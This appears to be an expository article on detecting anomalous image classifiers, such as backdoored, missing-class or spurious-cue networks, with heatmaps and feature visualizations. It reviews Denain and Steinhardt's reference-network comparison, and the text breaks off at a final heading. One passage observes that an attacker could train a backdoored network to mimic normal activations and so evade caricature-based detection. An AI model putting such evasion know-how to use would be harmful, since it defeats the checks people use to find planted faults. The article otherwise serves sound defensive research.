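# Detecting out-of-distribution anomalies in image classifiers with visualization methods

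## Anomalies that accuracy misses, and the visualizations used to look for them

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a label for it, such as "harmonica" or "backpack". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which get their behaviour from millions of numerical weights set during training. No engineer writes down the rule that separates harmonicas from backpacks, so nobody can look it up afterwards. Visualization methods are one attempt to recover it by turning the network's inner workings into pictures. Some of these pictures are heatmaps that mark the regions of a photograph that influenced the label, and others are synthetic images that strongly activate a chosen part of the network. Developers would like to use them to find faults, especially those that ordinary testing misses because no test image triggers them. Experiments on how well this works have so far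 had mixed results.

### What a validation score leaves out

A network learns from a training set, a collection of images with their correct labels. Training feeds the images through the network in batches, measures the error of the outputs, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Developers keep back a second labelled collection, the validation set. Validation accuracy is the fraction of these images that the finished network labels correctly. Most experiments on this question use ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) trained the classifier in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* on an edition with 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes.

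Validation images normally come from the same source as the training images, so validation accuracy estimates how the network will do on further images from that source but guarantees nothing about other images. Two networks that agree on every validation image have the same accuracy, even if they behave differently on other inputs. An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that the training and validation data do not represent, such as a photograph with an odd sticker in one corner when no image in either set has such a sticker. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that a test set can also reinforce a bias in the data. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard illustration, a collection in which every bird appears against blue sky. A network that has learned only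 to recognise sky will score well on such a collection, so its accuracy will not reveal the mistake.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) measured how much classifiers with nearly the same test accuracy can differ on other kinds of images. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network design, with identical procedures except for the random seed, which fixes the random choices in training. On the ImageNet validation set, the copies had a mean accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the mean fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The correlation between accuracy on clean and on corrupted images was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so clean accuracy could not be used to pick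 the copies that would do better on corrupted images. The team also tested the copies on ObjectNet, a collection of images that show familiar objects in varied settings and positions. On average, two copies gave different labels to 51% of its images, compared with 25% of the ImageNet images from the same classes.

The same work describes ten classifiers of diabetic eye disease that differed only in the random starting weights of the last training stage. Two of them had nearly identical calibration (how closely a network's confidence matches its accuracy) on images from the four types of camera in the training data, but their calibration differed markedly on images from a fifth type, absent from training. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, found a similar pattern in 1,000 smaller networks. After he removed the noise caused by the finite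 size of the test sets, accuracy varied between runs by 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet images and by 0.257 points on a collection of sketches. He doesn't explain the difference. Other properties may vary even more. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds for certified robustness, a measure of how often one can prove that no small change to an input alters the output.

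These results make it harder to identify abnormal networks. If ordinary networks disagree on unusual inputs, a single network's odd answer to such an input is weak evidence of a fault. A standard of normality has to allow for how much ordinary networks' answers vary on these inputs.

### Stark and subtle anomalies

In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) train a set of reference networks normally, with different random seeds. They count a network as anomalous if its behaviour differs from that of the reference networks, whether or not the difference is harmful. Some of the 24 anomalous networks in their study came from training methods that other researchers had designed to make classifiers more robust.

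They divide anomalies into two groups. A stark anomaly noticeably lowers overall validation accuracy. One of their examples is a network that other researchers had trained on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet that makes a network rely more on shape and less on texture. It labels 60.2% of the normal validation images correctly, compared with about 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A subtle anomaly leaves overall accuracy nearly unchanged and appears only on particular inputs. For example, a network trained without any images of one class, such as backpacks, mislabels every backpack, but its overall accuracy looks normal.

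Suppose a validation set has 1,000 equally frequent classes, and a normal network correctly classifies a share *p* of the images in one class, such as backpacks. A network that never recognises this class but otherwise behaves normally loses *p*/1,000 in overall accuracy. The loss is at most 0.1 percentage points, and 0.076 points for a class of average difficulty, with *p* about 0.76. The network may even regain a little of this accuracy, since it no longer mistakes members of similar classes for backpacks.

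Accuracy also varies between normal networks. Denain and Steinhardt cite D'Amour and colleagues for a standard deviation of 0.001 (0.1 percentage points) between training runs that differ only in seed, which is as large as the greatest possible loss of accuracy. If accuracies roughly follow a bell curve, about one normal network in four falls 0.076 points or more below the mean by chance. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, separately measured a similar spread. Across 50 seeds on each of three pretrained networks, he found standard deviations between 0.08 and 0.11 points and a gap of about 0.4 points between the best and worst seeds. He thinks this understates the variation, because all runs of a given network began from the same pretrained weights.

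But most of the spread seems to come from which images happen to be in the validation set. Jordan split the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures, into two halves, and found that fully trained networks that did unusually well on one half did hardly better than average on the other. He estimates that with unlimited validation images, the spread on ImageNet would be 0.034 points. Losing an average class would lower accuracy by about two standard deviations of that size. So overall accuracy could in principle hint at a missing class, given far more validation images than ImageNet provides.

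Listing validation accuracy class by class is a much easier way to find the missing class. The network's training set had no backpacks, but the validation set still contains them, so accuracy for that class will be zero. This anomaly therefore does not fit Denain and Steinhardt's description of their subtle anomalies as differing from normal behaviour only on out-of-distribution data. The same is partly true of a network that they trained on photographs with blurred faces. Its overall accuracy drops by less than one point, but accuracy falls heavily for classes such as "harmonica", where the blur covers the object itself. "Subtle" here means only that average accuracy hides the anomaly, and the validation set may still reveal it.

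A backdoor is a planted association between a trigger, such as a small patch in the image, and a wrong output. If no validation image contains the trigger, even the finest breakdown of the validation results won't reveal the backdoor. Methods that look inside the network are therefore most needed for this kind of anomaly.

Some kinds of anomaly lower accuracy noticeably only when they affect enough of the training data. Denain and Steinhardt trained networks on images with the number of the correct class printed in the bottom right corner. This number is a spurious cue, a signal that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. When every training image carried the number, accuracy on ordinary validation images fell sharply. When half or fewer carried it, the drop nearly disappeared. Whether accuracy misses this kind of anomaly therefore depends on how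 many training images carry the cue and how large a drop counts as noticeable.

Finding an anomalous network is a different task from flagging unusual inputs. A flagging system takes the network as given and looks for inputs outside its competence. D'Amour and colleagues mention one successful approach, which trains several networks and compares their predictions. Adebayo and colleagues, in their classification of bugs, separate defects in the training data or the network's weights from defects in the input at test time. This section is about defects in the training data and weights. An inspector wants to know whether the network itself is faulty, ideally before an input arrives that would trigger the fault.

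### Heatmaps over an input image

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and, in most designs, then applies the ReLU function, ReLU(*z*) = max(*z*, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the unit's activation. In convolutional networks, which are common in image work, units form grids called feature maps, in which every cell responds to the same pattern at a different place in the image. The final layer has one unit per class, and that unit's activation is the class's score *S*. The network labels the image with the highest-scoring class.

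An attribution map is a heatmap over one input image that scores how much each pixel or region contributed to a class score. The simplest is the gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues. Their reasoning starts from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels. There the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but in the close neighbourhood of a given image *I* a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient, the rate at which *S* changes when each pixel changes slightly. The user runs the image through the network, picks a class, and lets the computer work backwards from the score through the layers to the pixels, a procedure known as backpropagation. For the pixel in row *i* and column *j* the map then shows

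M(i, j) = max over the colour channels of |∂S / ∂I(i, j, channel)|

A single backward pass is enough, so the method is very fast.

Gradient maps are known to miss some inputs that affect the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As *x* rises from 0 to 1, the output also rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would assign the input no importance, even though setting *x* to 0 would reduce the output to 0. The output of a large network can flatten in the same way when the evidence for a class is already overwhelming.

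Integrated gradients is their remedy. The user supplies a second image, the baseline *x*′, which stands for the absence of information and is usually plain black. The computer blends gradually from the baseline to the actual image *x*, takes the gradient at every step, and adds the results up. With *F* for the output that one wants to explain, pixel *i* receives

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

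In the toy network with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in output. In general, the attributions of all pixels add up to this change, F(x) − F(x′). In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps replaces the integral. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), that many steps are enough to come within 5% of it.

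The first factor in the formula gives any pixel with the same value as the baseline an attribution of exactly zero, regardless of how the network uses that pixel. With a black baseline, the map cannot highlight a cue made of black pixels. The choice of baseline therefore partly determines which cues someone looking for faults can see in the map.

Sundararajan and colleagues derived their method from formal requirements because they had given up on testing attribution methods experimentally. They report that none of the tests they considered could distinguish a fault in the network from a fault in the attribution method, or either of these from artefacts of altering the data. Anyone who sees a strange heatmap while looking for anomalies therefore has to decide whether the network or the attribution method is at fault. One way to resolve this is to introduce a fault deliberately, so that the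 right answer is known in advance.

Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Striving for Simplicity*, changes the backward pass at each ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal wherever the unit's input was negative on the way forward. The deconvolutional network, an earlier technique of Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, blocks it wherever the signal coming back is itself negative. Guided backpropagation does both. If *z* is the unit's input on the forward pass and *R* the signal that arrives from the layer above,

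signal passed down = R if z > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0

Guided backpropagation maps show only the paths through the network that raise the chosen activation at every stage. The maps are sharp and pleasant to look at, but they no longer show the true gradient and may reveal little about the class in question. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, applied the method to a photograph of a dog and a cat and obtained nearly the same map for "boxer" as for "tiger cat".

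Grad-CAM, their own method, gives up fine detail for a closer tie to the class. It works on the feature maps *A*ₖ of the last convolutional layer, which respond to high-level content such as parts of objects and still preserve where in the image that content lies. The computer first averages the gradient of the class score over all *Z* cells of each feature map, which gives the map a weight:

wₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂S / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

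It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and discards negative values:

L(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j) )

The final ReLU keeps only regions that raise the class score, since those that lower it probably belong to other objects. The resulting map is coarse. In the older VGG and AlexNet designs, it is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which the software enlarges to the size of the photograph, so a small cue in a corner may appear only as a faint blur. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged grid, pixel by pixel, with the guided backpropagation map. A pixel stays bright only if both maps mark it, so the product combines the detail of guided backpropagation with the class-specificity of Grad-CAM. In the pet photograph, it highlights the cat's stripes and leaves the dog dark.

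Occlusion requires only the network's outputs, not its gradients. The user covers one patch of the image, runs the network again, and records how far the class score falls, then repeats this across the image to map the drops. Zeiler and Fergus used the technique in their early work on convolutional networks. The map is easy to interpret because it shows the effect of a real intervention. However, the method needs one run per patch position, and Selvaraju and colleagues report that Grad-CAM produces similar maps with orders of magnitude less computation. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a subtler problem with perturbation in general. An image with a grey square in it may itself be out of distribution, so the score may fall because the training data contained no such images, even if the covered region was unimportant.

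### Images made by optimisation, and concepts chosen in advance

A feature visualization is an image optimised to activate a chosen unit, layer or output strongly. The procedure resembles training turned around: the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. Simonyan and colleagues start from a blank image and adjust it step by step to maximise

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where the second term penalises extreme pixel values and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They maximise the raw class score and avoid the probability that the network computes from it. The probability of "goose" also rises when the scores of all other classes fall, so an image optimised for probability need not contain much goose. No photograph enters the process at any point. The user only chooses what to activate.

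The images show some of what excites the unit, but not everything, because the optimisation finds one local maximum and a unit may respond to several quite different things. Springenberg and colleagues had a related difficulty with the deconvolutional approach. Without an input image, it produced clear patterns for the lower layers of their network but no recognisable structure for the higher ones. They argued that higher layers tolerate so much variation in appearance that no single image maximally activates a unit there, and concluded that for those layers one has to start from a photograph.

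Caricatures do so. A caricature is a feature visualization that shows what one layer responds to in a given input image. Write *a*(*x*) for the list of all activations in the chosen layer when the input is *x*. The computer searches for a new image *x*′ that maximises the inner product

a(x′) · a(x)

This product is large when *x*′ activates the same units as the photograph, and more strongly. The caricature therefore exaggerates the features that the layer responds to and drops the rest. Denain and Steinhardt ran 512 steps of optimisation for each caricature. As is usual for feature visualization, they added regularisation and random distortions of the image, because optimising the formula alone does not produce usable pictures.

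Concept activation vectors start from an idea in the user's head. Suppose someone suspects that a classifier relies on stripes when it recognises zebras. She collects a few dozen pictures of striped things and a similar number of random pictures, runs them all through the network, and records the activations in one layer. A simple linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups of activations. The direction perpendicular to its dividing surface, pointing towards the stripes, is the concept activation vector *v*. For a photograph *x* of a zebra, the quantity

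∇S(a(x)) · v

is the rate at which the zebra score changes when the layer's activations move a little in the direction of "more stripes". The usual summary is the share of zebra photographs for which this rate is positive. It is a number, and strictly speaking no picture at all, but researchers use it alongside the visual methods and for the same purposes.

### What the user supplies, and what that puts within reach

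| Method | Image or concept from the user | Other choices | Access to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | one input image | class | gradients |
| Guided backpropagation | one input image | class or unit | gradients, with a changed rule at each ReLU |
| Integrated gradients | one input image | class, baseline | gradients |
| Grad-CAM | one input image | class, layer | activations and gradients |
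| Guided Grad-CAM | one input image | class, layer | activations and gradients, with the changed rule |
| Occlusion | one input image | class, size and colour of the patch | outputs only |
| Feature visualization | nothing | unit, layer or class | gradients |
| Caricature | one input image | layer | activations and gradients |
| Concept activation vector | example images of a named concept, and images of the class | class, layer | activations and gradients |

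The second column matters most for detecting anomalies. A gradient map depends only on how the score behaves very close to the image, and integrated gradients only on how it behaves between the baseline and the image. If a backdoored network behaves exactly like a normal one whenever the trigger is absent, its gradient maps for photographs without the trigger will be identical to the normal network's, and inspecting ten thousand of them won't expose the backdoor. In practice, planting a backdoor shifts the weights, which may leave small side effects on clean images. Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and caricatures draw on internal activations, which can differ even where the outputs agree. A comparison with reference networks might pick up these side effects, but it gives no assurance against a careful attacker.

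Casper and colleagues argue that tools that work on a dataset can only characterise behaviour on features the user can sample in advance, and that a user who has the relevant images may do just as well by looking at how the network labels them. This seems right for backdoors and missing classes. A user who has a photograph with the trigger can run the network and see the wrong label, and a heatmap adds at most the trigger's location. The argument is weaker for spurious cues. When a network identifies a bird by the blue sky behind it, the label is correct, so the output doesn't reveal the problem, but a heatmap that highlights the sky would. The user then needs only an ordinary validation image, provided that the heatmap is faithful and the user interprets it correctly.

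Concept activation vectors can test a suspected cue, such as stripes, hospital markings or forks, across many images at once. But someone has to choose the concepts first, so a cue nobody has thought of will not be tested.

In principle, feature visualization avoids both restrictions. Since it starts from no photograph and no concept, it could produce an image of a trigger that the inspector has never seen, and the 1,000 class outputs of an ImageNet network are few enough to visualize one by one. Casper and colleagues class it as a form of feature synthesis, a term that covers any method that constructs inputs to provoke a chosen behaviour. However, if a class output responds to geese and also, through a backdoor, to a picture of a strawberry, the optimization may produce feathers and beaks every time. Even if it produces the strawberry, a person still has to recognize it among the distorted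 shapes and swirling textures that such images typically contain.

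## Comparing anomalous networks with normal ones

Normal networks that differ only in their random seed give different answers to unusual inputs, and their visualizations differ as well. A strange heatmap is therefore evidence of a fault only if it is stranger than those that normal networks produce. To measure this, Denain and Steinhardt generated visualizations from 12 reference networks and 24 anomalous ones, using the same 50 photographs, and calculated whether each anomalous network's visualizations stood out from those of the reference networks. They tested Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and caricatures. The comparison is automatic, so the results do not depend on anyone's skill at reading heatmaps.

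The 50 photographs are a sample from ImageNet. Denain and Steinhardt reserve the images that provoke each network's abnormal behaviour for a different test, so detection doesn't require the inspector to already have a backdoor's trigger. But it can succeed on a backdoored network only if planting the backdoor also changed how the network processes ordinary photographs.

### The reference networks and the seven families of anomaly

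The 12 reference networks are all ResNet-50s trained on the same data with the same procedure but different seeds. The 24 anomalous networks belong to seven families, three of which, with 10 networks in total, count as stark.

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier provably insensitive to small changes in its input. The system adds random noise to a photograph many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent label. Ordinary networks classify noisy images poorly, so developers train the network on noisy images. More noise strengthens the guarantee but lowers accuracy, because it destroys detail that the network uses to tell similar classes apart.

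Adversarial training protects against changes that an attacker has chosen to do as much damage as possible. At each training step, the computer searches for the change δ to the image *x* that most increases the error, within a size limit ε, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image. In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average over all training images of

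max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of error(θ, x + δ, correct label)

The limit ε sets the strength of the training. With a large ε, the network has to ignore many fine patterns that help it classify ordinary photographs, so its accuracy on those photographs drops. With a very small ε, the procedure is almost the same as ordinary training.

The remaining family of networks that differ starkly from normal ones was trained on stylized images. Software repaints each photograph in the style of a painting, so an elephant may have the texture of brushstrokes.

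The other 14 networks count as subtle. Some were trained on images with the number of the correct class printed in the corner, and the share of numbered images varied between networks. Others contain a backdoor, which an attacker usually plants by adding a trigger to some of the training images and changing their labels to the one the attacker wants. The last two families are networks trained with classes missing and networks trained on photographs with blurred faces.

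The families of anomalous networks differ in how much their training was altered. Noise, adversarial changes and repainting affect every training image, so they can influence every weight. Leaving out one class of 1,000 removes about 0.1% of the training images and leaves the rest unchanged. A method that compares the networks' visualizations of ordinary photographs therefore has much less difference to detect when only a class is missing.

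### The distance between two pictures

The simplest way to compare two pictures is to subtract them pixel by pixel, but the result corresponds poorly to what people see. If two heatmaps contain the same thin bright outline, but it is shifted by two pixels in one of them, the outlines don't overlap and the pixel difference is large, even though a person would call the pictures the same.

Denain and Steinhardt use LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, which reduces this problem by comparing the pictures inside a second neural network. This distance network is separate from the classifiers under inspection. The computer feeds it both pictures, *u* and *v*, and records the activations in several layers. At each position *p* in layer *l*, it takes the list of activations across all feature maps and scales the list to length 1, which gives û(*l*, *p*) for one picture and v̂(*l*,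 *p*) for the other. The distance is then

d(u, v) = Σₗ (1/Pₗ) Σₚ ‖ wₗ ⊙ (û(l, p) − v̂(l, p)) ‖²

where Pₗ is the number of positions in the layer and ⊙ means that each entry in the list of differences is multiplied by its own weight in wₗ. The developers of LPIPS fitted these weights to human judgements. They showed people an image patch with two distorted versions of it, asked which version looked more like the original, and chose weights that reproduced the answers.

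LPIPS approximates human judgement of similarity on distorted pieces of photographs. Heatmaps and caricatures look quite different from those, so the approximation may be worse on them.

### The anomaly score

Write *v*(*N*, *x*) for the picture that a given method makes from network *N* and photograph *x*, and R₁ to R₁₂ for the reference networks. The natural measure of how unusual *N* looks is its average distance from the reference networks:

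(1/12) Σᵢ d( v(N, x), v(Rᵢ, x) )

This number means little alone. Some photographs produce nearly the same heatmap in every normal network, while others, perhaps cluttered scenes with several objects, produce a different one each time. The average also depends on the method, because caricatures contain more detail than the coarse grids of Grad-CAM. Dividing by the average distance among the reference networks, which form 66 pairs, removes both effects:

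score(N, x) = [ (1/12) Σᵢ d( v(N, x), v(Rᵢ, x) ) ] / [ (1/66) Σ_{i<j} d( v(Rᵢ, x), v(Rⱼ, x) ) ]

A score of 1 means that *N* is as far from the reference networks as they are, on average, from one another. A score of 1.4 means that *N* is 40% further away.

The following example illustrates the calculation with invented numbers and only three reference networks, A, B and C. Suppose that, for one photograph, the heatmaps of A and B are 0.20 apart, those of A and C 0.24, and those of B and C 0.22, which gives an average of 0.22. The heatmap of a suspect network, X, is 0.30, 0.28 and 0.35 from those of A, B and C, and the heatmap of a fourth normal network, Y, is 0.21, 0.20 and 0.22 from them.

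| Network | Average distance from the (other) reference networks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A (reference) | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| B (reference) | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| C (reference) | 0.23 | 1.05 |
| Y (normal) | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| X (suspect) | 0.31 | 1.41 |

The real experiment repeats this for all 50 photographs and averages each network's scores. Denain and Steinhardt count a network as detected if its average is higher than that of every reference network. If the test used only the example photograph, X would be detected and Y would not, because C scores higher than Y.

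### How often a normal network would fail the test

Suppose someone tests a thirteenth normal network that differs from the other 12 only in its seed. Each of the 13 is equally likely to have the most unusual pictures, so the new one would rank first 1 time in 13, which gives a false alarm rate of about 7.7%. The actual rate is slightly higher because the experiment counts distances to the new network in its own score but not in the scores of the reference networks. An unusual new network therefore doesn't raise the threshold it has to exceed.

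Even if a network's rank is far above the bar, this test can't provide stronger evidence than that 1 in 13 without assumptions about how normal scores are distributed. Reducing the false alarm rate to 5% would take 19 reference networks, and reducing it to 1% would take 99. The rate matters a great deal when faults are rare. Suppose an inspector has 1,000 networks, 10 of which have a backdoor, and a method that detects all 10. At the 1 in 13 rate, about 76 of the 990 sound networks would also set off the alarm, so fewer than one alarm in eight would be genuine.

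The threshold also depends on a single network, the most eccentric of the 12. If that network happens to be far from the rest, the threshold is high and subtle anomalies may fall below it, whereas if the 12 happen to be unusually alike, the threshold is low. The same threshold applies to every anomalous network, so the 24 results for each method are not independent trials.

It is also unclear whether a reference network's own score includes its distance of zero from itself. The table above leaves this distance out. Denain and Steinhardt's printed formula averages over all 12 reference networks, and their text does not mention an exception for when the network being scored is one of them. In the example, counting the zeros would lower the scores of A, B and C to 0.67, 0.64 and 0.70. The normal network Y, still at 0.95, would then set off a false alarm.

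With 12 reference networks the effect is smaller but still serious. Each reference score would shrink to 11/12 of its proper value, so their average would be 0.92 instead of 1. A new normal network with a typical score of 1 would exceed them all unless a reference network was 9% further from the others than average. Means over 50 photographs probably vary less than that between seeds, in which case most normal networks would fail the test.

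The results suggest that the calculation left the zeros out. Caricatures and integrated gradients did not flag any missing-class or blurred-face network. If the threshold had been too low by a twelfth, we would expect even harmless networks to exceed it regularly. But one unusual reference network could have kept the threshold high even with the zeros counted. Anyone can check this using the anomaly scores that Denain and Steinhardt have published along with the weights of all 36 networks. For any photograph and method, the 12 reference scores must average exactly 1 if the zeros were left out and exactly 11/12 if they were counted.

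### What the five methods detected

| Method | Stark anomalies detected (of 10) | Subtle anomalies detected (of 14) | All (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caricatures | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| Integrated gradients | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Guided backpropagation | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Grad-CAM | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 9 | 4 | 13 |

The methods detected stark anomalies with little difficulty. This increases confidence in the experiment, since a test that missed a network trained on repainted photographs would be useless for detecting subtler anomalies. The result is less useful to a developer, who can find a stark anomaly with less effort by measuring accuracy.

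Even the best method detected only half of the 14 networks with subtle anomalies, and Denain and Steinhardt conclude that visualization methods "struggle to identify more subtle anomalies". If all 14 had been indistinguishable from normal networks, each method would still have detected about one by chance. Grad-CAM detected four, which is more than chance would predict, but not by a wide margin. The figures also don't support a firm ranking of the methods, because a difference of one or two networks in 14 could easily come from the choice of reference networks or photographs. Networks in the same family also resemble one another, so a method that detects one is likely to detect others in that family.

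The totals obscure differences between families of anomalies. Together, caricatures and integrated gradients detected every backdoored network and every network trained with printed class numbers, but neither method detected any network with missing classes or blurred faces.

An inspector who also has a labelled validation set can use per-class accuracy to find a missing class or the damage from blurred faces, but not a backdoor. The two visualization methods are therefore most needed for this subtler anomaly, and they detected it without the trigger.

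Raising an alarm when either method responds can double the rate of false alarms, to as much as 2 in 13, or about 15%. The backdoors in the experiment were also not designed to evade this kind of comparison. An attacker who expected it could train the backdoored network to keep its activations on ordinary photographs close to those of a normal network. Caricatures depend on those activations, so this could make the backdoor harder to detect.

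One possible reason integrated gradients respond to a backdoor on a photograph without the trigger is that the method also takes gradients at blends of the photograph with the baseline. The training data contain few images like these blends, so two networks that agree on the photograph may still differ on the blends. However, normal networks will also disagree more on the blends, so using them could make the method less sensitive.

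### Why a missing class leaves so little trace

The sample of photographs explains much of the failure on missing classes. If the 50 photographs are a random draw from 1,000 equally frequent classes, the chance that at least one shows a backpack is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

In the other 95% of draws, a network trained without backpacks receives only photographs of things it was trained on normally. Even when a backpack appears, averaging dilutes the effect. If that photograph scores 2 and the other 49 score 1, the mean is 1.02, which an ordinary reference network may well exceed.

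A larger sample wouldn't solve the problem. About 3,000 photographs would give a 95% chance of including a backpack, but backpacks would still make up only about a thousandth of the average. An inspector could instead calculate a separate mean for each class, so that backpack photographs are averaged only with each other. But this would require 1,000 tests per network, and at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 13, a normal network would set off about 77 false alarms. The inspector would need far more reference networks, or a stricter rule, before an alarm for "backpack" was good evidence of an anomaly.

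Dilution is a weaker explanation for blurred faces. Many ImageNet classes contain photographs of people, so a random sample is likely to include some faces, and the network saw blurred versions of such photographs throughout its training. The visualizations still look normal, which suggests that blurring faces has little effect on how the network handles most photographs. Its errors are concentrated in the few classes where the blur hides the object, and the dilution argument does apply to those classes.

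### Borderline cases

Several families have a setting that controls the anomaly's strength, so they show how large a change must be before a method responds. Some methods fail on weak adversarial training. Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM each miss one of the 10 stark networks, while caricatures and integrated gradients detect them all.

Calling such a network "stark" may be misleading, because adversarial training changes little when ε is small enough, and finding no difference may be a reasonable result. But two methods did find the difference, so it was present in the networks' internals and the other three methods missed it. Grad-CAM could miss small changes in how a network uses fine detail because it produces only a coarse grid over the photograph. This doesn't explain why guided backpropagation, which produces sharp pictures, also misses them.

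The opposite problem arises with printed class numbers. Denain and Steinhardt call this whole family of anomalies subtle, even for the network trained with a number on every image. That network does poorly on ordinary photographs because it learned to read the class from a number in the corner, which they lack. The label "subtle" would fit if accuracy were measured on numbered images like those this network trained on, but the anomaly is stark on ordinary images.

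Moving this network to the stark group would leave 13 subtle ones. If caricatures are among the methods that detect it, their result on subtle anomalies would fall only slightly, from 7 of 14 to 6 of 13. The networks with fewer numbered images matter more. Their accuracy on ordinary photographs is almost normal, yet caricatures and integrated gradients together detect all of them, so for this family the methods provide information that accuracy does not.

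Some alarms may also come from differences in training unrelated to the anomaly. Other researchers trained the stylized-image network, and their learning rate, training time and image cropping may have differed from those used for the reference networks. Any of these differences could alter a heatmap. The cleanest control would be a normal network trained with the other team's procedure. The blurred-face network is a partial control, since Denain and Steinhardt trained it separately from the reference networks and on altered images. Caricatures and integrated gradients did not flag it, so separate training alone is evidently not enough to cause an alarm.

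### Other layers and other distance networks

Two choices in the experiment could have hidden a real difference. Each caricature shows the response of one layer, but an anomaly might change only some layers. The network that LPIPS uses to measure distance might also be insensitive to the change that matters. Denain and Steinhardt therefore report results for single caricature layers, and for LPIPS with two other networks, VGG and SqueezeNet.

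These choices affect which subtle anomalies the test detects, so the exact counts for subtle anomalies are less reliable than those for stark ones. None of the choices makes the test reliably detect the missing-class and blurred-face networks. Across all the variants in these additional results, only four of the 144 tests on these networks flag an anomaly.

At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 13, 144 tests should produce about 11 alarms even if all the networks are normal. There were only four, so there is no sign that any variant detects the anomaly. The shortfall itself means little, because the tests reuse the same few networks, photographs and reference networks. If the reference group includes one unusual network, for example, it will suppress alarms in many tests at once.

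The four alarms also show the risk of choosing a layer or distance network after seeing the results. An inspector who tries two dozen combinations on a normal network will often find one that makes it look anomalous. A fair test must fix the combination in advance or use a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of combinations tried.

### Whether the test is too easy or too hard

Denain and Steinhardt argue that their test is easy to pass. A method passes if its pictures of an anomalous network differ more from those of normal networks than the normal networks' pictures differ from each other. Nobody has to notice the difference, understand it, or work out what is wrong with the network. An inspector would want to do all of this in practice. Denain and Steinhardt also find that the methods generally fail even to separate inputs that cause abnormal behaviour from those that do not.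 If a method's pictures of a faulty network lie within the normal range, it is hard to see how a person could use them to find the fault.

The argument is strong for the typical case but weaker for small, local differences. LPIPS averages over the whole image, so a difference confined to 1% of the area contributes roughly 1% of what it would if it covered everything. For example, a network's heatmaps might resemble the normal ones except for a faint bright spot in the same corner of each. The spot could be too small to raise the mean score above the threshold, but anyone looking through the 50 heatmaps would find it suspicious.

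People also know what the pictures should show. Measured by LPIPS, a heatmap that highlights the sky behind a bird may be no further from the normal heatmaps than one that highlights a different part of the bird, but only the first suggests a spurious cue. A human inspector has information that is missing from the anomaly score, so a visualization method's failure on the automatic test does not prove that its pictures are useless.

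But human inspectors can't keep track of how much the pictures from 12 normal networks vary, and they easily invent explanations for a strange picture. The automatic test at least measures how strange a normal network's pictures can be.

### Where an inspector would find reference networks

The test requires normal networks that match the network being checked in design, data and training. Denain and Steinhardt acknowledge this requirement, which is the most serious obstacle to using their test outside the laboratory. Someone checking a finished classifier usually has only that network. The developer may not have released the training data, and training 12 more networks costs 12 times as much as training the original.

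Even access to the original training data would not be enough. If those data contain a spurious cue or images with a backdoor trigger, every network trained on them will acquire the same fault, and the suspect network would look normal next to the reference networks. A useful comparison requires clean data, but an inspector who has clean data and can train a dozen networks on them could use one of those networks instead of the suspect one.

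The comparison still makes sense in some situations. A company might want to check a new network from a contractor against networks it already trusts from earlier training runs. For popular designs and public datasets, one group could train the reference networks once and share them. Denain and Steinhardt have released 12 ResNet-50s that would serve as references for other ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet.

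An inspector might also settle for reference networks that match the suspect less closely, such as networks of a similar design with somewhat different training. This would make the test less sensitive. The anomaly score is measured relative to the spread among the reference networks, which grows when they differ in more than their seeds, so a backdoored network could stay well within the normal range. If the reference networks match one another closely but not the suspect, a harmless difference in training procedure may produce a false positive.

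Even perfectly matched reference networks are a limited standard of normality. An inspector might switch to unusual photographs to provoke a hidden fault, but the results of D'Amour and colleagues suggest that the reference networks would also disagree more with each other on those photographs. The fault would then have to produce a larger difference to stand out. Some reference networks may also have weaknesses on such inputs that no one noticed because their validation accuracy was normal.

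## Whether heatmaps single out the inputs that set off an anomaly

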